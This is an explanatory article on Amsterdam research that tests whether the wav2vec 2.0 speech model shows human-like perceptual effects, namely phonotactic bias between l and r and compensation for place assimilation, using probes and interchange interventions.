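# Human-like biases in speech models: the studies by Jelle Zuidema, Marianne de Heer Kloots and Charlotte Pouw

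## The speech models and the human listening effects they are tested for

wav2vec 2.0 is a neural network that turns raw speech audio into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one every 20 milliseconds. A team at Facebook published it in 2020, and its purpose was practical: to cut the amount of transcribed speech that speech recognition software needs. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam have since tested whether it responds to ambiguous or altered speech sounds the way people do.

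In a classic listening experiment by Massaro and Cohen, listeners heard artificial sounds that lay between l and r. They tended to report the same sound as an r after a t and as an l after an s. English has many words that begin with "tr" and "sl" and practically none that begin with "tl" or "sr", so the listeners' reports leaned toward the consonant that English allows in that position. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, ran a version of the experiment on wav2vec 2.0, a network trained on English speech, and found the same tendency. The "biases" in the title are perceptual tendencies of this kind, not social prejudices, which other members of the same lab study.

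Willem Zuidema is associate professor of computational linguistics and cognitive science at the university's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC). He signs his papers as Willem, but ILLC's *People* page also calls him Jelle. Marianne de Heer Kloots, who has a background in linguistics and cognitive science, and Charlotte Pouw, who works on methods for interpreting speech models, joined his lab as doctoral students. In 2024, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema wrote the l/r study for Interspeech, a speech technology conference. The same year, Pouw and de Heer Kloots published *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* in the journal *Computational Linguistics* with Zuidema and Afra Alishahi of Tilburg University, who also supervises Pouw. They examined words such as "clean" when a speaker says "cleam" before "pan", and found that the network often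 writes "clean" anyway. Part of the motive for this work is linguistic. In *Linguists should learn to love speech-based deep learning models*, de Heer Kloots, Boersma and Zuidema (2026) argue that audio models can be used to address questions about language that written text leaves out.

### Speech sounds and their neighbours

A phoneme is a category of speech sound that distinguishes words in a language. /l/ and /r/ are phonemes of English because replacing /l/ with /r/ turns "light" into "right" (slashes mark phonemes). The sound of a phoneme varies a lot with the speaker, the neighbouring sounds and the recording conditions, so a listener cannot recognise it just by matching the sound to a fixed template.

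To study how people sort sounds into phonemes, experimenters build a continuum, a series of artificial sounds that changes in small steps from one phoneme to another. If the series runs from "light" to "right", listeners report "light" near one end and "right" near the other, and the point where their reports switch is the category boundary. In Massaro and Cohen's experiment, a preceding t moved this boundary toward the /l/ end, so that listeners reported more of the series as /r/, and a preceding s moved it the other way. Such effects are generally largest in the middle of the series, where the sound itself is most ambiguous.

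Listeners in that experiment draw on phonotactics, the rules and tendencies that govern which sounds can follow each other in a language. English phonotactics allows "tree" but not "tlee". When a sound is unclear, listeners are also influenced by whether one end of the series is a real word and by the surrounding sentence.

The second paper deals with place assimilation, which produces a sound that is unambiguous but wrong for the word. A consonant takes on the place of articulation of the next consonant, meaning the spot in the mouth where the speaker forms it. Speakers form the n of "clean" by touching the tongue to the ridge behind the upper teeth, and the p of "pan" by closing the lips. When they are in a hurry, they close the lips early, and "clean pan" comes out as "cleam pan". In English this affects t, d and n before sounds made with the lips (p, b, m) or with the back of the tongue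 (k, g and the "ng" of "sing").

When a speaker says "cleam pan", listeners rarely notice the change and take the first word to be "clean". This recovery of the intended word is called compensation, and Pouw and colleagues review evidence that it depends on what follows the word. In a 1996 experiment, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson had people decide whether something was a word after hearing "wickeb prank" or "wickeb game". People responded faster after "wickeb prank". The p of "prank" could have turned the d of "wicked" into a b, which makes it a viable context for the change, whereas the g of "game" could not have and is an unviable context. If listeners had merely treated "wickeb" as a sloppy version of the nearest real word, the next word should have made no difference.

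### From waveform to vectors

The network in *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) has two parts. The first is a stack of seven convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the waveform. The first layer shortens the sequence by a factor of five and each of the other six halves it, so the stack produces one output vector, or frame, for every 320 input samples. At 16,000 samples per second, that is one frame every 20 milliseconds. Each frame summarises 400 samples, or 25 milliseconds, so neighbouring windows overlap by 5 milliseconds.

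Most speech sounds last longer than one such window, so at this stage the vectors for an l contain almost no information about the t or s before it. Any effect of phonotactic context must therefore come from the second part of the network.

That second part is a Transformer, the architecture also used in text-based language models. The base version of wav2vec 2.0 has 12 Transformer layers and about 95 million parameters, and the large version has 24 layers and about 317 million parameters. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes how much information each frame should take from each of the other frames, and adds that information to the frame's vector. After a few layers, the vector for a given 20 milliseconds can reflect the whole recording, including what comes later. A person who hears "cleam" has to wait for the "pan", whereas wav2vec 2.0 processes the whole recording at once,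 so the p is available from the first Transformer layer on. This difference in timing matters when comparing the model with human listeners.

### Pre-training on audio alone

Nothing in this architecture is specific to English. Anything the network encodes about English comes from training. The first stage, pre-training, uses only untranscribed audio. For the models that matter most here, that audio was LibriSpeech, a collection of 960 hours of English audiobooks.

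The procedure hides parts of the recording, in the form of frames that come out of the convolutional layers, and trains the network to identify what was there. The training program picks 6.5 percent of the frames at random as starting points and replaces each of these, along with the nine frames after it, with the same filler vector. Because the stretches can overlap, about 49 percent of all frames end up hidden, in gaps that last 299 milliseconds on average. Baevski and colleagues found that hiding single frames instead made the task trivial and gave poor results in speech recognition later on.

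The network does not have to reconstruct the hidden audio itself. A separate module converts each original frame into one of a limited stock of units, by choosing one entry from each of two learned lists of 320. That allows 102,400 combinations at most. For every hidden frame, the network's output vector has to lie closer to the correct unit than to 100 distractors, which are units from other hidden frames of the same recording. Training minimises the quantity

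$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q}} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

where $c_t$ is the Transformer's output at hidden frame $t$, $q_t$ is the correct unit, the sum runs over the correct unit and all the distractors, and sim is cosine similarity, a measure of how far two vectors point in the same direction. The constant $\kappa$, set to 0.1, sharpens the contrast between near and distant candidates. A second term in the training objective pushes the network to use the whole stock of units instead of a handful.

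Because the distractors come from the same recording, the speaker's voice does little to reveal the right candidate. The limited stock of units also helps. When Baevski and colleagues used the unconverted frames as targets, the network picked the right candidate more often (78 percent of the time, up from 62), but speech recognition got worse. They attribute this to traces of the speaker and background noise in the unconverted frames, which make the task easier without teaching the network anything general about speech.

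Phonotactics could get in this way. If the gap starts right after a t, candidates that sound like r are more likely to be correct than candidates that sound like l, so a network whose weights reflect this will score better. Experiments are needed to show whether training actually has this effect.

### Fine-tuning on transcripts

A pre-trained model outputs vectors rather than text. To turn it into a speech recogniser, engineers add one output layer on top and fine-tune the network, which means training it further on recordings with transcripts. The fine-tuned model that Pouw and colleagues studied was trained this way on 960 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech. The convolutional layers stay frozen during fine-tuning, so any difference between the pre-trained and fine-tuned versions must arise in the Transformer or the new output layer.

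The new layer assigns each frame a probability for each of about thirty symbols, mostly letters. There are about fifty frames per second, far more than there are letters in a second of speech, and the transcript does not indicate which letter belongs to which frame. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) handles this by adding a "blank" symbol, merging consecutive repeated symbols, and then deleting the blanks. With a hyphen for the blank, the frame-by-frame output "cc-ll-eea-nn" becomes "clean". A double letter is kept only if a blank separates the two letters. During training, CTC raises the total probability of all the frame-by-frame sequences that reduce to the correct transcript, so nobody has to mark where each letter begins.

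The mistakes of lightly trained versions show what this round of training adds. After only ten minutes of transcribed speech, the large model got the sounds about right but misspelled words, writing "al" for "all", "stil" for "still" and "now" for "know". With all 960 hours, and without a separate language model, the base model got 3.4 percent of words wrong on the cleaner of two LibriSpeech test sets and 8.5 percent on the harder one. The Amsterdam group deliberately chose a version without a language model. In older recognisers, a separate component held the statistics of which sounds and words tend to follow each other. In this version, any such statistics have to be in the network's own weights.

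For the Amsterdam studies, the important difference between the two versions is that only the fine-tuned model has been given letters. Letters already sort sounds into categories, grouping the many sounds written "l" together and separating them from those written "r". English spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation in general, but for consonants such as l, r, m and n, a letter is close to a label for the phoneme. If only the fine-tuned model had a bias toward r after t, the obvious explanation would be that it had learned this from spelling, where "tr" is common and "tl" is rare at the start of a word. The same bias in a model that was only pre-trained would have to come from sound alone.

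Some theories of speech perception hold that people need a sensitivity to symbolic categories to find stable units in the variable speech signal. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) present networks trained on audio as a counterpoint, because these networks show how much structure a system can learn from the statistics of a continuous signal.

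Pre-training uses no letters, but it does use categories, because its targets come from a finite set of units. Baevski and colleagues compared these units with phoneme labels that human annotators had given to a set of recordings, and found that many of the units specialised in particular speech sounds. However, the network learns the units during training, and there are far more of them than the forty or so phonemes of English. A pre-trained model can therefore count as evidence against the need for ready-made symbols, but it is weaker evidence against the need for discrete units of any kind.

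### What a probe can show

A fine-tuned model outputs a transcription that researchers can read, but a pre-trained model and the inner layers of both kinds produce only vectors. The standard way to find out what these vectors contain is a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how researchers run a trained network on a set of inputs, store the vectors from one layer, and train a second, usually simple, classifier to predict some property from them, such as which phoneme a frame belongs to. If the classifier does well on new examples, the vectors contain information about that property.

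De Heer Kloots and Zuidema trained probes to tell l from r in recorded words. On untrained networks with random weights, the probes were right 62 to 71 percent of the time, so a score of 70 percent would mean very little. They reached 90 to 99 percent on trained networks, including one trained on recordings of non-speech sounds. A high score on clear examples of l and r may therefore reflect little more than a good encoding of sound in general.

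Better baselines do not solve a deeper problem with probes. The probe and the network learn separately, so the probe's success shows only that the information is present. The network may not use it. For instance, the vectors of speech models contain clear traces of a speaker's voice, but transcription does not require them. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this concern on text-based networks in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They set up training tasks in which a given linguistic property was of no use, and probes could still read that property from the networks' vectors. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probes found a rich catalogue of information in networks from 2016 to 2019, but they urge care about what its presence proves.

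Zuidema's lab proposed probing in 2016 under the name "diagnostic classification", at about the same time as two other teams, according to ILLC's *Our research* page. Belinkov cites a 2018 paper by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema as an example of treating a probe's success as a sign of how the network does its job. That year the lab also proposed a way to check such interpretations, which is to change the information inside the network and see whether the output changes with it. In an interchange intervention, one version of this check, researchers run the network on two recordings, copy the activity of a single component from one run into the other, and see whether the transcription changes.

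Changing the recording is also an experiment of this kind. If a model outputs the same ambiguous sound as "r" after t and as "l" after s, the preceding consonant must have affected the output, whatever any probe finds. This test cannot show where in the network the effect occurs. Both 2024 papers use probes to look for it inside the network, and Pouw and colleagues also use interventions.

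## Ambiguous l and r sounds: the test of phonotactic bias

A speech synthesiser can turn an l into an r by lowering the starting frequency of the third formant, one of the bands of energy that distinguish speech sounds. Massaro and Cohen (1983), in *Phonological context in speech perception*, used this to make seven syllables ranging from "lee" to "ree", and put each of them after p, t, s or v. English allows both l and r after p at the start of a word, and neither after v, so p and v served as comparisons for t and s.

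Six students heard the 28 combinations many times in random order. On the first day they pressed one of eight buttons, labelled from PLE to VRE, and on the second day one of two, L or R. On both days they reported r most often after t and least often after s, with p and v in between. Seven other students showed the same pattern in a second experiment.

The sound of the t could have caused this regardless of the listeners' knowledge of English, for instance by masking part of the next sound. To check, Massaro and Cohen gave three of the six listeners syllables in which the third formant of the first consonant matched the sound that followed. For the other three, that formant stayed at a fixed frequency. The context effect was about the same in both groups, but the check was modest, with only three people per group and one acoustic property varied.

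They also fitted a formula for the probability that a listener reports r:

$$P(r) = \frac{T\,C}{T\,C + (1-T)(1-C)}$$

Here $T$ is how r-like the sound itself is and $C$ is how strongly the preceding consonant supports r, both on a scale from 0 to 1. On the first day of the second experiment, the average estimates of $C$ were 0.823 after t and 0.095 after s. For the middle sound of the series, $T$ was 0.612, so the formula gives 88 percent r reports after t and 14 percent after s. For the sound at the r end, $T$ was 0.985, and the formula gives nearly 100 percent after t and 87 percent after s. Switching the consonant therefore changes the predicted share of r reports by 74 percentage points in the middle and about 12 at the end, although each consonant has the same $C$ in both positions. Massaro and Cohen concluded that context adds evidence without changing how the listener analyses the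 sound itself.

### Building the syllables

De Heer Kloots and Zuidema kept most of this design but changed the vowel. In the 1983 series, "tree" is a word but "tlee" is not, so a listener who tends to hear r after t may just be favoring a real word. With the vowel of "sit", the syllables become "lih" and "rih", and none of the combinations is a word.

A drawback of the new vowel is that English words do not end in it, as Moreton points out in *Evidence for Phonological Grammar in Speech Perception*, so even "trih" breaks a rule of English. The ending is the same after t and s, so it should not by itself produce a difference between them, but it does make the syllables less similar to the speech in the audiobooks that the network learned from.

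The syllables came from two American voices in Google's text-to-speech system, one male and one female. The system could not pronounce "tlih" and tended to read out the letters instead. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema therefore generated "lizz" and "rizz", cut off the final z, and joined the rest to consonants taken from "vizz", "tizz" and "sizz". This also helped because the t came from a syllable where a vowel followed it, so it contains no trace of an upcoming l or r.

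They then morphed each l syllable into its r counterpart in 11 steps, numbered 0 to 10, using WORLD, a program that can blend two recordings by interpolating their pitch, spectrum and noise. Each voice had four continua, one with lih–rih alone and three with the same pair after v, t or s.

### Four measures of preference

De Heer Kloots and Zuidema used one measure based on letters, which only the fine-tuned model outputs, and three that look inside the network.

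For the letter measure, they took the highest probability that L and R each reached in any frame of the target sound, and counted the letter with the higher value as the model's choice. This imitates the choice listeners had to make between two buttons. But it doesn't show that at some steps, such as 4 to 6 of the female voice's lih–rih continuum, both letters had low probabilities and another character was the most probable.

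Embedding similarity works on any layer of any version of the network. It averages the vectors over the target sound to get one vector, $X$, and compares this with reference vectors for a clear r and a clear l, which come from the ends of the continuum:

$$\mathrm{sim}(X, R) = 1 - \frac{D(X, R)}{D(X, R) + D(X, L)}$$

$D$ is cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point in the same direction. In an invented example, an ambiguous sound after t lies 0.10 from the r reference and 0.30 from the l reference, so its score is 1 − 0.10/0.40, or 0.75. If the same sound after s lies 0.24 from r and 0.16 from l, its score is 0.40. A score above 0.5 means the vector is closer to r, so the sound falls on the r side after t and on the l side after s. The difference between the scores, 0.35, is the size of the context effect at that step in that layer.

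If each continuum supplies its own references, the score is 0 at the l end and 1 at the r end whatever the network does, because $X$ is itself one of the references there. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (Kirby, Krehan and Gubian, 2026) applies the measure to Mandarin tones and leaves out the end steps for this reason. *Ganong-like lexical effects and categorical bias in neural ASR* (Dawid, 2026), a bachelor's thesis on t and d, instead averages the references over both contexts, which puts the two continua on a common scale.

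De Heer Kloots and Zuidema trained their probes on 4,000 word pronunciations from TIMIT, a corpus of phonetically transcribed American English, and applied them to the synthetic syllables. A probe outputs a probability for any vector, even one from a sound unlike those it was trained on, so its outputs for the morphed sounds should be interpreted with some caution.

The last measure, which they call the CTC-lens, is more experimental. It applies the output layer that normally converts the final vectors into letters to the vectors of an earlier layer, an idea borrowed from work on text models. For the pre-trained model, they used the output layer of its fine-tuned counterpart. A probe is trained separately for each layer, whereas the lens involves no further training, so it can detect a bias only if the information is already in a form that the output layer can use.

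### What the networks did

The first check showed that the fine-tuned base model sorted the morphed sounds into two categories. L had a high probability at one end and R at the other, with a single switch near the middle. The switch came at step 5 in both letter probabilities and embedding similarity at the output layer.

The preceding consonant changed where the switch from l to r occurred. Averaged over the two voices, it came at step 4 after t and at step 6 after s, so the sound at step 5 counted as an r after t and as an l after s. Massaro and Cohen's listeners showed a shift in the same direction.

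Embedding similarity showed no such effect in the first Transformer layer. The effect emerged around the fourth layer and remained high through to the output. The preceding consonant is available from the first layer on, so the bias appeared later than it could have. This loosely resembles Massaro and Cohen's view that context does not affect the analysis of the sound itself, although in the convolutional layers the narrow time window guarantees this independence.

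The effect also tended to be largest for the most ambiguous sounds, as it is in people. Part of this resemblance may come from the measure. If each continuum supplies its own references, the scores for the two contexts have to match at both ends and can differ only in between. The shift from step 4 to step 6 does not have this problem when it is calculated from letter probabilities.

In the pre-trained model, a similar but smaller bias emerged around the fourth or fifth layer. Experience with speech seems to matter, since two control networks that were not trained on speech showed no clear effect. One had the same architecture with random weights, which makes it unlikely that the architecture or the recordings alone produce the bias. The other, from Millet and Dunbar's *Do self-supervised speech models develop human-like perception biases?* (2022), was pre-trained on 600 hours of non-speech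 "acoustic scenes". Probes could tell clear examples of l and r apart in this network too, so the missing bias is not due to a failure to separate the two sounds.

To compare all models and measures, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema took each layer's largest difference between the t and s continua at any intermediate step. This tends to overstate the bias, because the largest of nine noisy values will usually be above zero even where there is no effect. They acknowledge that the untrained network and the one trained on acoustic scenes also have high peaks by this method. The curves that show the difference at every step are better evidence that the controls lack the bias.

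All the internal measures suggested some bias in the pre-trained base model. Embedding similarity showed the clearest difference between this model and its fine-tuned version. In the large model, the CTC-lens gave different results from the other measures. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema suggest that the earlier layers, and the pre-trained large model, may encode the bias in a form that the letter layer cannot decode until the last layers of the fine-tuned model convert it. This is plausible because the letter layer was trained only on final-layer vectors. For the same reason, a lens result showing no bias is weak evidence that there is none.

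### Is pre-training enough to learn phonotactics?

De Heer Kloots and Zuidema conclude that the network can learn something about English phonotactics without letters as a training target, and that predicting hidden stretches of speech could be enough. The pre-trained model never received letters, so it clearly did not need them for what it learned, but it is less certain that it learned English phonotactics.

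Research on human listeners has run into the same difficulty. French does not allow "tl" at the start of a word, and French listeners tend to hear it as "kl", but critics pointed out that "tl" might be hard for everyone to hear. Hallé and Best (2007), in *Dental-to-velar perceptual assimilation*, therefore played Hebrew syllables to French and Hebrew speakers. Hebrew allows both clusters, as in "tlulim" (steep) and "klulim" (included). The French listeners had trouble telling "tl" from "kl", while the Hebrew listeners did not. Speakers of American English, which also bans "tl", did about as badly as the French.

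The equivalent for wav2vec 2.0 would be a version trained on Hebrew or another language that allows "tl". If its boundary moved toward l after t as far as the English model's did, English phonotactics could not explain the shift. The network trained on acoustic scenes cannot serve as this comparison, because its training differed from the English model's in much more than which clusters occurred.

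An acoustic explanation is plausible. Kirby and colleagues cite an experiment in which context affected how even Japanese quail sorted speech sounds. A network trained on speech in any language might learn how a t or an s usually alters the next sound and adjust for that, without learning which clusters the language doesn't allow. Massaro and Cohen varied the acoustics of the first consonant to test for a similar effect, but the network study had no such condition.

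Millet and Dunbar's work is another reason to make the comparison. They tested self-supervised models against French- and English-speaking listeners and found that wav2vec 2.0 seemed to develop a universal space for speech sounds rather than one specific to its training language. This is compatible with a phonotactic bias, since a network could represent individual sounds in a general way and still learn which ones tend to occur together. But their finding makes it harder to assume that a human-like bias in wav2vec 2.0 comes from English.

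Even if the bias comes from English, it could reflect either a rule about which sounds can go together or how often they do, because "tr" is both legal and common in English and "tl" is neither. Massaro and Cohen left this question open for human listeners, and Moreton later tested it with vowels between "ee" and "ih" at the end of invented words. English doesn't allow words to end in "ih" after either "gr" or "kr", but words ending in "gree" occur 453 times per million words and words ending in "kree" only 10 times. If listeners relied on frequency, their boundary between the two vowels should have moved further after "gr". Among 14 listeners it moved equally far in both cases, which Moreton takes as evidence for a rule.

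A network trained to predict hidden sounds can be expected to learn how often different sound sequences occur. It could therefore show the same bias as people after t and s, but for a different reason. The l/r experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but a version of Moreton's design could.

The experiment was also small, which limits what it can support. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema tested one pair of phonemes in two synthetic voices and did not play the syllables to people. Massaro and Cohen's listeners heard a different vowel and a different set of steps between l and r, so only the direction of the effect is comparable. Nobody knows whether the model's two-step shift is larger or smaller than a person's would be.

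For the pre-trained model, all the evidence comes from its internal vectors. The model also outputs a choice among candidate units for a hidden frame, but the study did not test whether that choice leans toward r after t. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema call the experiments exploratory. They say that the results do not support general conclusions about how common phonotactic sensitivity is in self-supervised models, and that such conclusions would require tests with a wider variety of sound contexts.

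## Assimilated sounds: transcriptions, probes and interventions

The sounds in the l/r experiment were ambiguous, whereas the m in "cleam pan" is clearly an m. A listener who takes the word to be "clean" therefore understands an n where the speaker pronounced an m. Psycholinguists have two main accounts of how people do this.

On the lexical account, people match what they hear against the words they know. "Cleam" is not a word and "clean" is close, so they settle on "clean". This account treats assimilation like any other noise, and the same process would repair a slip of the tongue. On the phonological account, people know implicitly that speakers can change an n to an m before a p, and they recover the n only if the next sound could have caused the change.

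The lexical account predicts that people will recover "clean" as often from "cleam spoon" as from "cleam pan". The phonological account predicts that they will recover it less often from "cleam spoon", because the s could not have turned an n into an m.

In a 2009 study, Darcy and colleagues tested this by asking 26 speakers of American English whether a sentence contained a word, such as "clean", that they also heard on its own. The listeners accepted "cleam" as "clean" more often in viable contexts. Other participants, who heard the altered words cut out of their sentences, did not recover the original consonant. Compensation also depended on the listener's language. French has no place assimilation of this kind, and French listeners did not compensate for it. They did compensate for a French process that turns the b of "robe sale" (dirty dress) into a p, but English listeners did not.

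### Recognisers without a dictionary

Jiang, Dunbar and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling Perceptual Effects of Phonology with ASR Systems*, used the same recordings to find out how little knowledge a listener needs for this. They chose an older type of speech recogniser because its parts are separate. An acoustic model estimates how well each speech sound fits the audio, and a language model estimates which sounds are likely to occur or follow each other. They combined three acoustic models with four language models and trained every combination on 46 hours of English and, separately, on 36 hours of French. No combination had a dictionary, so none could match "cleam" to the nearest word.

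Some combinations still behaved like the listeners, compensating more for the English process after training on English and more for the French one after training on French. These had an acoustic model that took neighbouring sounds into account and a language model with at least some information about how common each sound is. They compensated without knowing any words, which makes the phonological account more plausible, although people may still use the words they know.

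To score the models, Jiang and colleagues used an index from the human study:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{viable} - \text{unviable}}{\text{unchanged} - \text{unviable}}$$

Each term is the share of sentences in which the listener or model accepts the word. The index is 1 if the "cleam" in "cleam pan" is accepted as "clean" as often as an unaltered "clean" is, and 0 if it is accepted only as often as the "cleam" in "cleam spoon".

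In one control test, Jiang and colleagues cut the words out of their sentences and compared the raw acoustics with those of the isolated words, using no trained model. For English place assimilation the index was 0.66, so the "cleam" from "cleam pan" was already acoustically closer to "clean" than the "cleam" from "cleam spoon" was, even though the speaker had been told to pronounce a full m in both. They suggest that the short analysis windows at the end of the word picked up some of the next consonant. Whatever the cause, the recordings contain information that people did not use when they heard the cut-out words but that a neural network might use.

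### Altered words that are not words

Pouw and colleagues ran these recordings through the fine-tuned base version of wav2vec 2.0. Each of the 16 target words was altered before a viable word ("cleam pan"), altered before an unviable word ("cleam spoon") and left unaltered before a control word ("clean fork"). Each pair appeared in three carrier sentences, giving 48 sentences per condition. The changes covered n, t and d before lip sounds and sounds made at the back of the mouth, and every altered form was a non-word. They measured the compensation rate, the percentage of transcriptions that contained the intended consonant.

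The compensation rate was higher in viable contexts than in unviable ones, as the phonological account predicts. But it was still 40 percent in unviable contexts, which that account does not explain. The transcriptions in the paper's appendix show the intended word in 36 of 48 viable sentences (75 percent), 18 of 48 unviable ones and 46 of 48 controls. The compensation rate can be slightly higher than these counts because it also includes outputs with the right consonant but the wrong word, such as "then leaflet" for "thin leaflet". The human listeners also compensated more often in viable contexts, but their overall rate was lower.

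The three carrier sentences repeat the same word pairs, so the experiment has closer to 16 independent cases than 48. The network wrote the intended word more often in the viable context for nine of the 16 words, and equally often in both contexts for the other seven. It transcribed "clean", "own" and "green" correctly every time, and these three words account for nine of its 18 correct transcriptions in unviable contexts. It never transcribed "tan", "plain" or "sad" correctly when they were altered. The average therefore combines words on which context had a strong effect with words on which it had none.

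The frequency of word pairs in the training transcripts could explain part of this. Pouw and colleagues counted how often each pair occurs there and found a moderate correlation (0.40) between that count and the probability that the network gave to the intended consonant. "Own choice" occurs 160 times, and the network wrote it correctly in all three sentences although the context was unviable. But frequency is not the whole explanation. "Mad brother" never occurs in the transcripts, and the network recovered it every time from "mab brother". "Great match" occurs about 40 times, and the network wrote "greak match" in two of the three sentences.

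Some of the errors also suggest knowledge of words. The network once wrote "wept pants" for "wep pants", and it wrote "playing condoes" for "plaing condoes". "Wept" and "playing" are real words, but not the correct ones here. Pouw and colleagues point out that the network could instead have treated these forms as results of other casual-speech processes, such as dropping the t of "wept".

The acoustic traces are a more serious complication. By the index above, the network's transcriptions score about 0.6, no higher than the 0.66 that Jiang and colleagues got from raw acoustics. The two numbers are only roughly comparable because they come from different procedures, but part of the context effect may already have been in the recordings of "cleam". Pouw and colleagues assume that a complete change forces the network to use linguistic cues. They did not check this directly by testing the cut-out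 words.

Networks of this kind can pick up faint traces of a missing sound. In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) studied recordings of African American English in which speakers had dropped the final t or d from words ending in "nt" or "nd". In a wav2vec 2.0 model that had only been pre-trained, the vectors for the remaining n still contained cues to which consonant was missing.

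### Altered words that are also words

If "cleam" turns into "clean" partly because "cleam" is not a word, then compensation should drop when the altered form is also a word. In "a quick run picks you up", for example, "run" can sound like "rum", and nothing in the sound of "rum" reveals the change. Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson had built sentences around such pairs for *Lexical ambiguity resolution and spoken word recognition* (2001). The original recordings were not available, so Pouw and colleagues had an American speaker record 38 of the sentences, each in a viable version ("I think a quick rum picks you up") and an unviable one ("I think a quick rum does you good").

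The network again compensated more often in viable contexts, but the difference was smaller and both rates were far lower than in the first experiment. It usually wrote the word as spoken, which is reasonable because "rum" fits the sentence as well as "run" does. Pouw and colleagues conclude that the rates were higher for non-words partly because the network had learned which words exist. The two experiments also differed in their words and speakers, so the comparison is imperfect, but repeating them with a male American speaker gave very similar results.

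"Lexical knowledge" is a loose term here, because the network has no list of words. Familiarity with common letter or sound sequences might be enough to make "cleam" an unlikely output. Dawid tested whether real words shift the boundary between t and d in the same fine-tuned model, and found only a weak effect in the last layer and the opposite effect in the layer before it.

The third experiment added a sentence before the test sentence to favour the intended word. For example, "It's best to start the day with a burst of activity" makes "run" more likely than "rum". Pouw and colleagues played the network each test sentence after a helpful sentence like this, after an unrelated one, or after silence. Every recording was eight seconds long, so the amount of audio could not explain a difference between the conditions.

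The network compensated equally often in all three conditions. The helpful sentence also did not make the intended consonant more probable without changing the transcription: the consonant's average probability was 0.14 after that sentence and 0.17 after silence.

In the original study, 83 British listeners heard such sentences. As the spoken "rum" ended, a word appeared on a screen, and they had to decide whether it was a real word. A faster response to "run" suggests that "run" was already active in the listener's mind. After a neutral beginning, responses were no faster. After a beginning whose meaning favoured "run", they were 20 milliseconds faster if the next word made the change viable, and no faster if it did not. So meaning made listeners consider "run", and the following sound determined whether they kept it.

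Wav2vec 2.0 could use the earlier sentence, since its attention covers the whole recording. Pouw and colleagues suggest that training did little to encourage this, because predicting a hidden stretch of sound or a letter rarely depends on the meaning of a previous sentence. They also briefly checked Whisper, a speech recogniser in which a second network produces the transcript piece by piece, using what it has already written. Whisper generally compensated more often than wav2vec 2.0, but the preceding sentence made no difference there either. They report this check only in a footnote, without figures, but it counts against the idea that any model trained to predict text would use the context as people do.

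### From the spoken to the intended consonant

To find out where in the network "cleam" becomes "clean", Pouw and colleagues applied probes to the non-words. For each altered word, they located the frame at which the network output the critical letter, took that frame's vector from every layer, and used a probe to classify each vector as the spoken consonant or the intended one. They trained a separate probe for each layer and each pair of consonants, on natural speech from TIMIT. For example, they trained the n/m probes on 3,325 frames of each sound.

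The probes favoured m in all layers when the network wrote "cleam", and n in all layers when the audio was an unaltered "clean". When the audio contained an m but the network wrote n, the probes favoured m in the early and middle layers and n in the later ones. Results for the t and d words were similar.

Pouw and colleagues grouped the cases by their final transcription, so the groups were almost bound to differ in the last layers. The earlier layers are more informative, because there the sound still resembled an m even in words that the network later corrected. If those recordings had contained strong traces of an n, the probes should have favoured n from the start. This makes the acoustic explanation less likely, though it does not exclude weak traces that only later layers use.

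The pre-trained model showed similar curves except in its final layers, where the three groups converged instead of separating. Pouw and colleagues attribute this to its training task, which requires the last layers to return to something close to the original sound. The switch to the intended consonant happens in the late layers, so the exception falls where the evidence matters most. The evidence that models compensate without any training on text is therefore weaker than the evidence for the l/r bias.

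### Swapping activity between two recordings

Probes cannot show what causes the switch, so Pouw and colleagues used interchange interventions. Their main example is the pair "thim packet" and "thim leaflet". The p of "packet" could have turned "thin" into "thim", but the l of "leaflet" could not. In the recordings they used, the network transcribed the two phrases as "thin packet" and "thim leaflet".

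They ran the network on "thim leaflet" but replaced the output of a single component with the output that component had produced on "thim packet". If the transcription then changed from "thim" to "thin", that component carried information that matters for compensation.

Each of the 12 Transformer layers has 13 components to swap. Twelve are attention heads, which copy information from some frames to others, and the last is a feed-forward block, which transforms each frame's vector separately. In either word, Pouw and colleagues swapped activity at one critical frame, at that frame and the three on each side of it, or over the whole word. The seven-frame window covers about 140 milliseconds, roughly the length of one speech sound.

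Replacing feed-forward activity in layers 1 to 5 with activity from the p of "packet" made the network transcribe the preceding word as "thin", with an n instead of an m, even though the audio still contained "leaflet". The swap had to cover the seven frames around the first sound of "leaflet", as a single frame was not enough. Swapping the whole word had no stronger effect, so familiarity with the pair "thin packet" is an unlikely explanation for this case.

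In layers 6 to 12, swapping the feed-forward blocks produced "thin" only when done within "thim" itself. By those layers, information about the next sound had evidently reached the frames of the m. A feed-forward block cannot move information between frames, so attention heads must have moved it. Head 3 in layer 4 and head 2 in layer 5 stood out, and replacing their output at "thim" also produced "thin".

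Pouw and colleagues then checked where these two heads got their information. For each frame, an attention head computes a "value vector", which holds the information that frame can pass to others. Swapping only the value vectors at the first sound of the next word had much the same effect as swapping the heads' output at "thim". This gives a fairly complete route for the example, in which early feed-forward blocks process the p, two heads carry the result back to the m, and later blocks turn the m into an n. This route also fits the late switch seen in the probe results.

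Pouw and colleagues repeated the analysis on several other pairs. Early feed-forward blocks consistently mattered at the next sound and later ones at the altered consonant, but the important attention heads varied between pairs. It is therefore unclear whether the network has one mechanism for place assimilation or several overlapping ones. The method swaps one component at a time, so it cannot show how components work together.

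The route through the network also explains only successful cases, because this kind of intervention needs a pair in which the network recovers the intended consonant in the viable sentence but not in the unviable one. Only about a third of the 48 pairs qualify. Even "thim packet" and "thim leaflet" qualify in only one of the three carrier sentences. In another, the network wrote "thin" both times, and in the third it wrote "thim packet" and "then leaflet".

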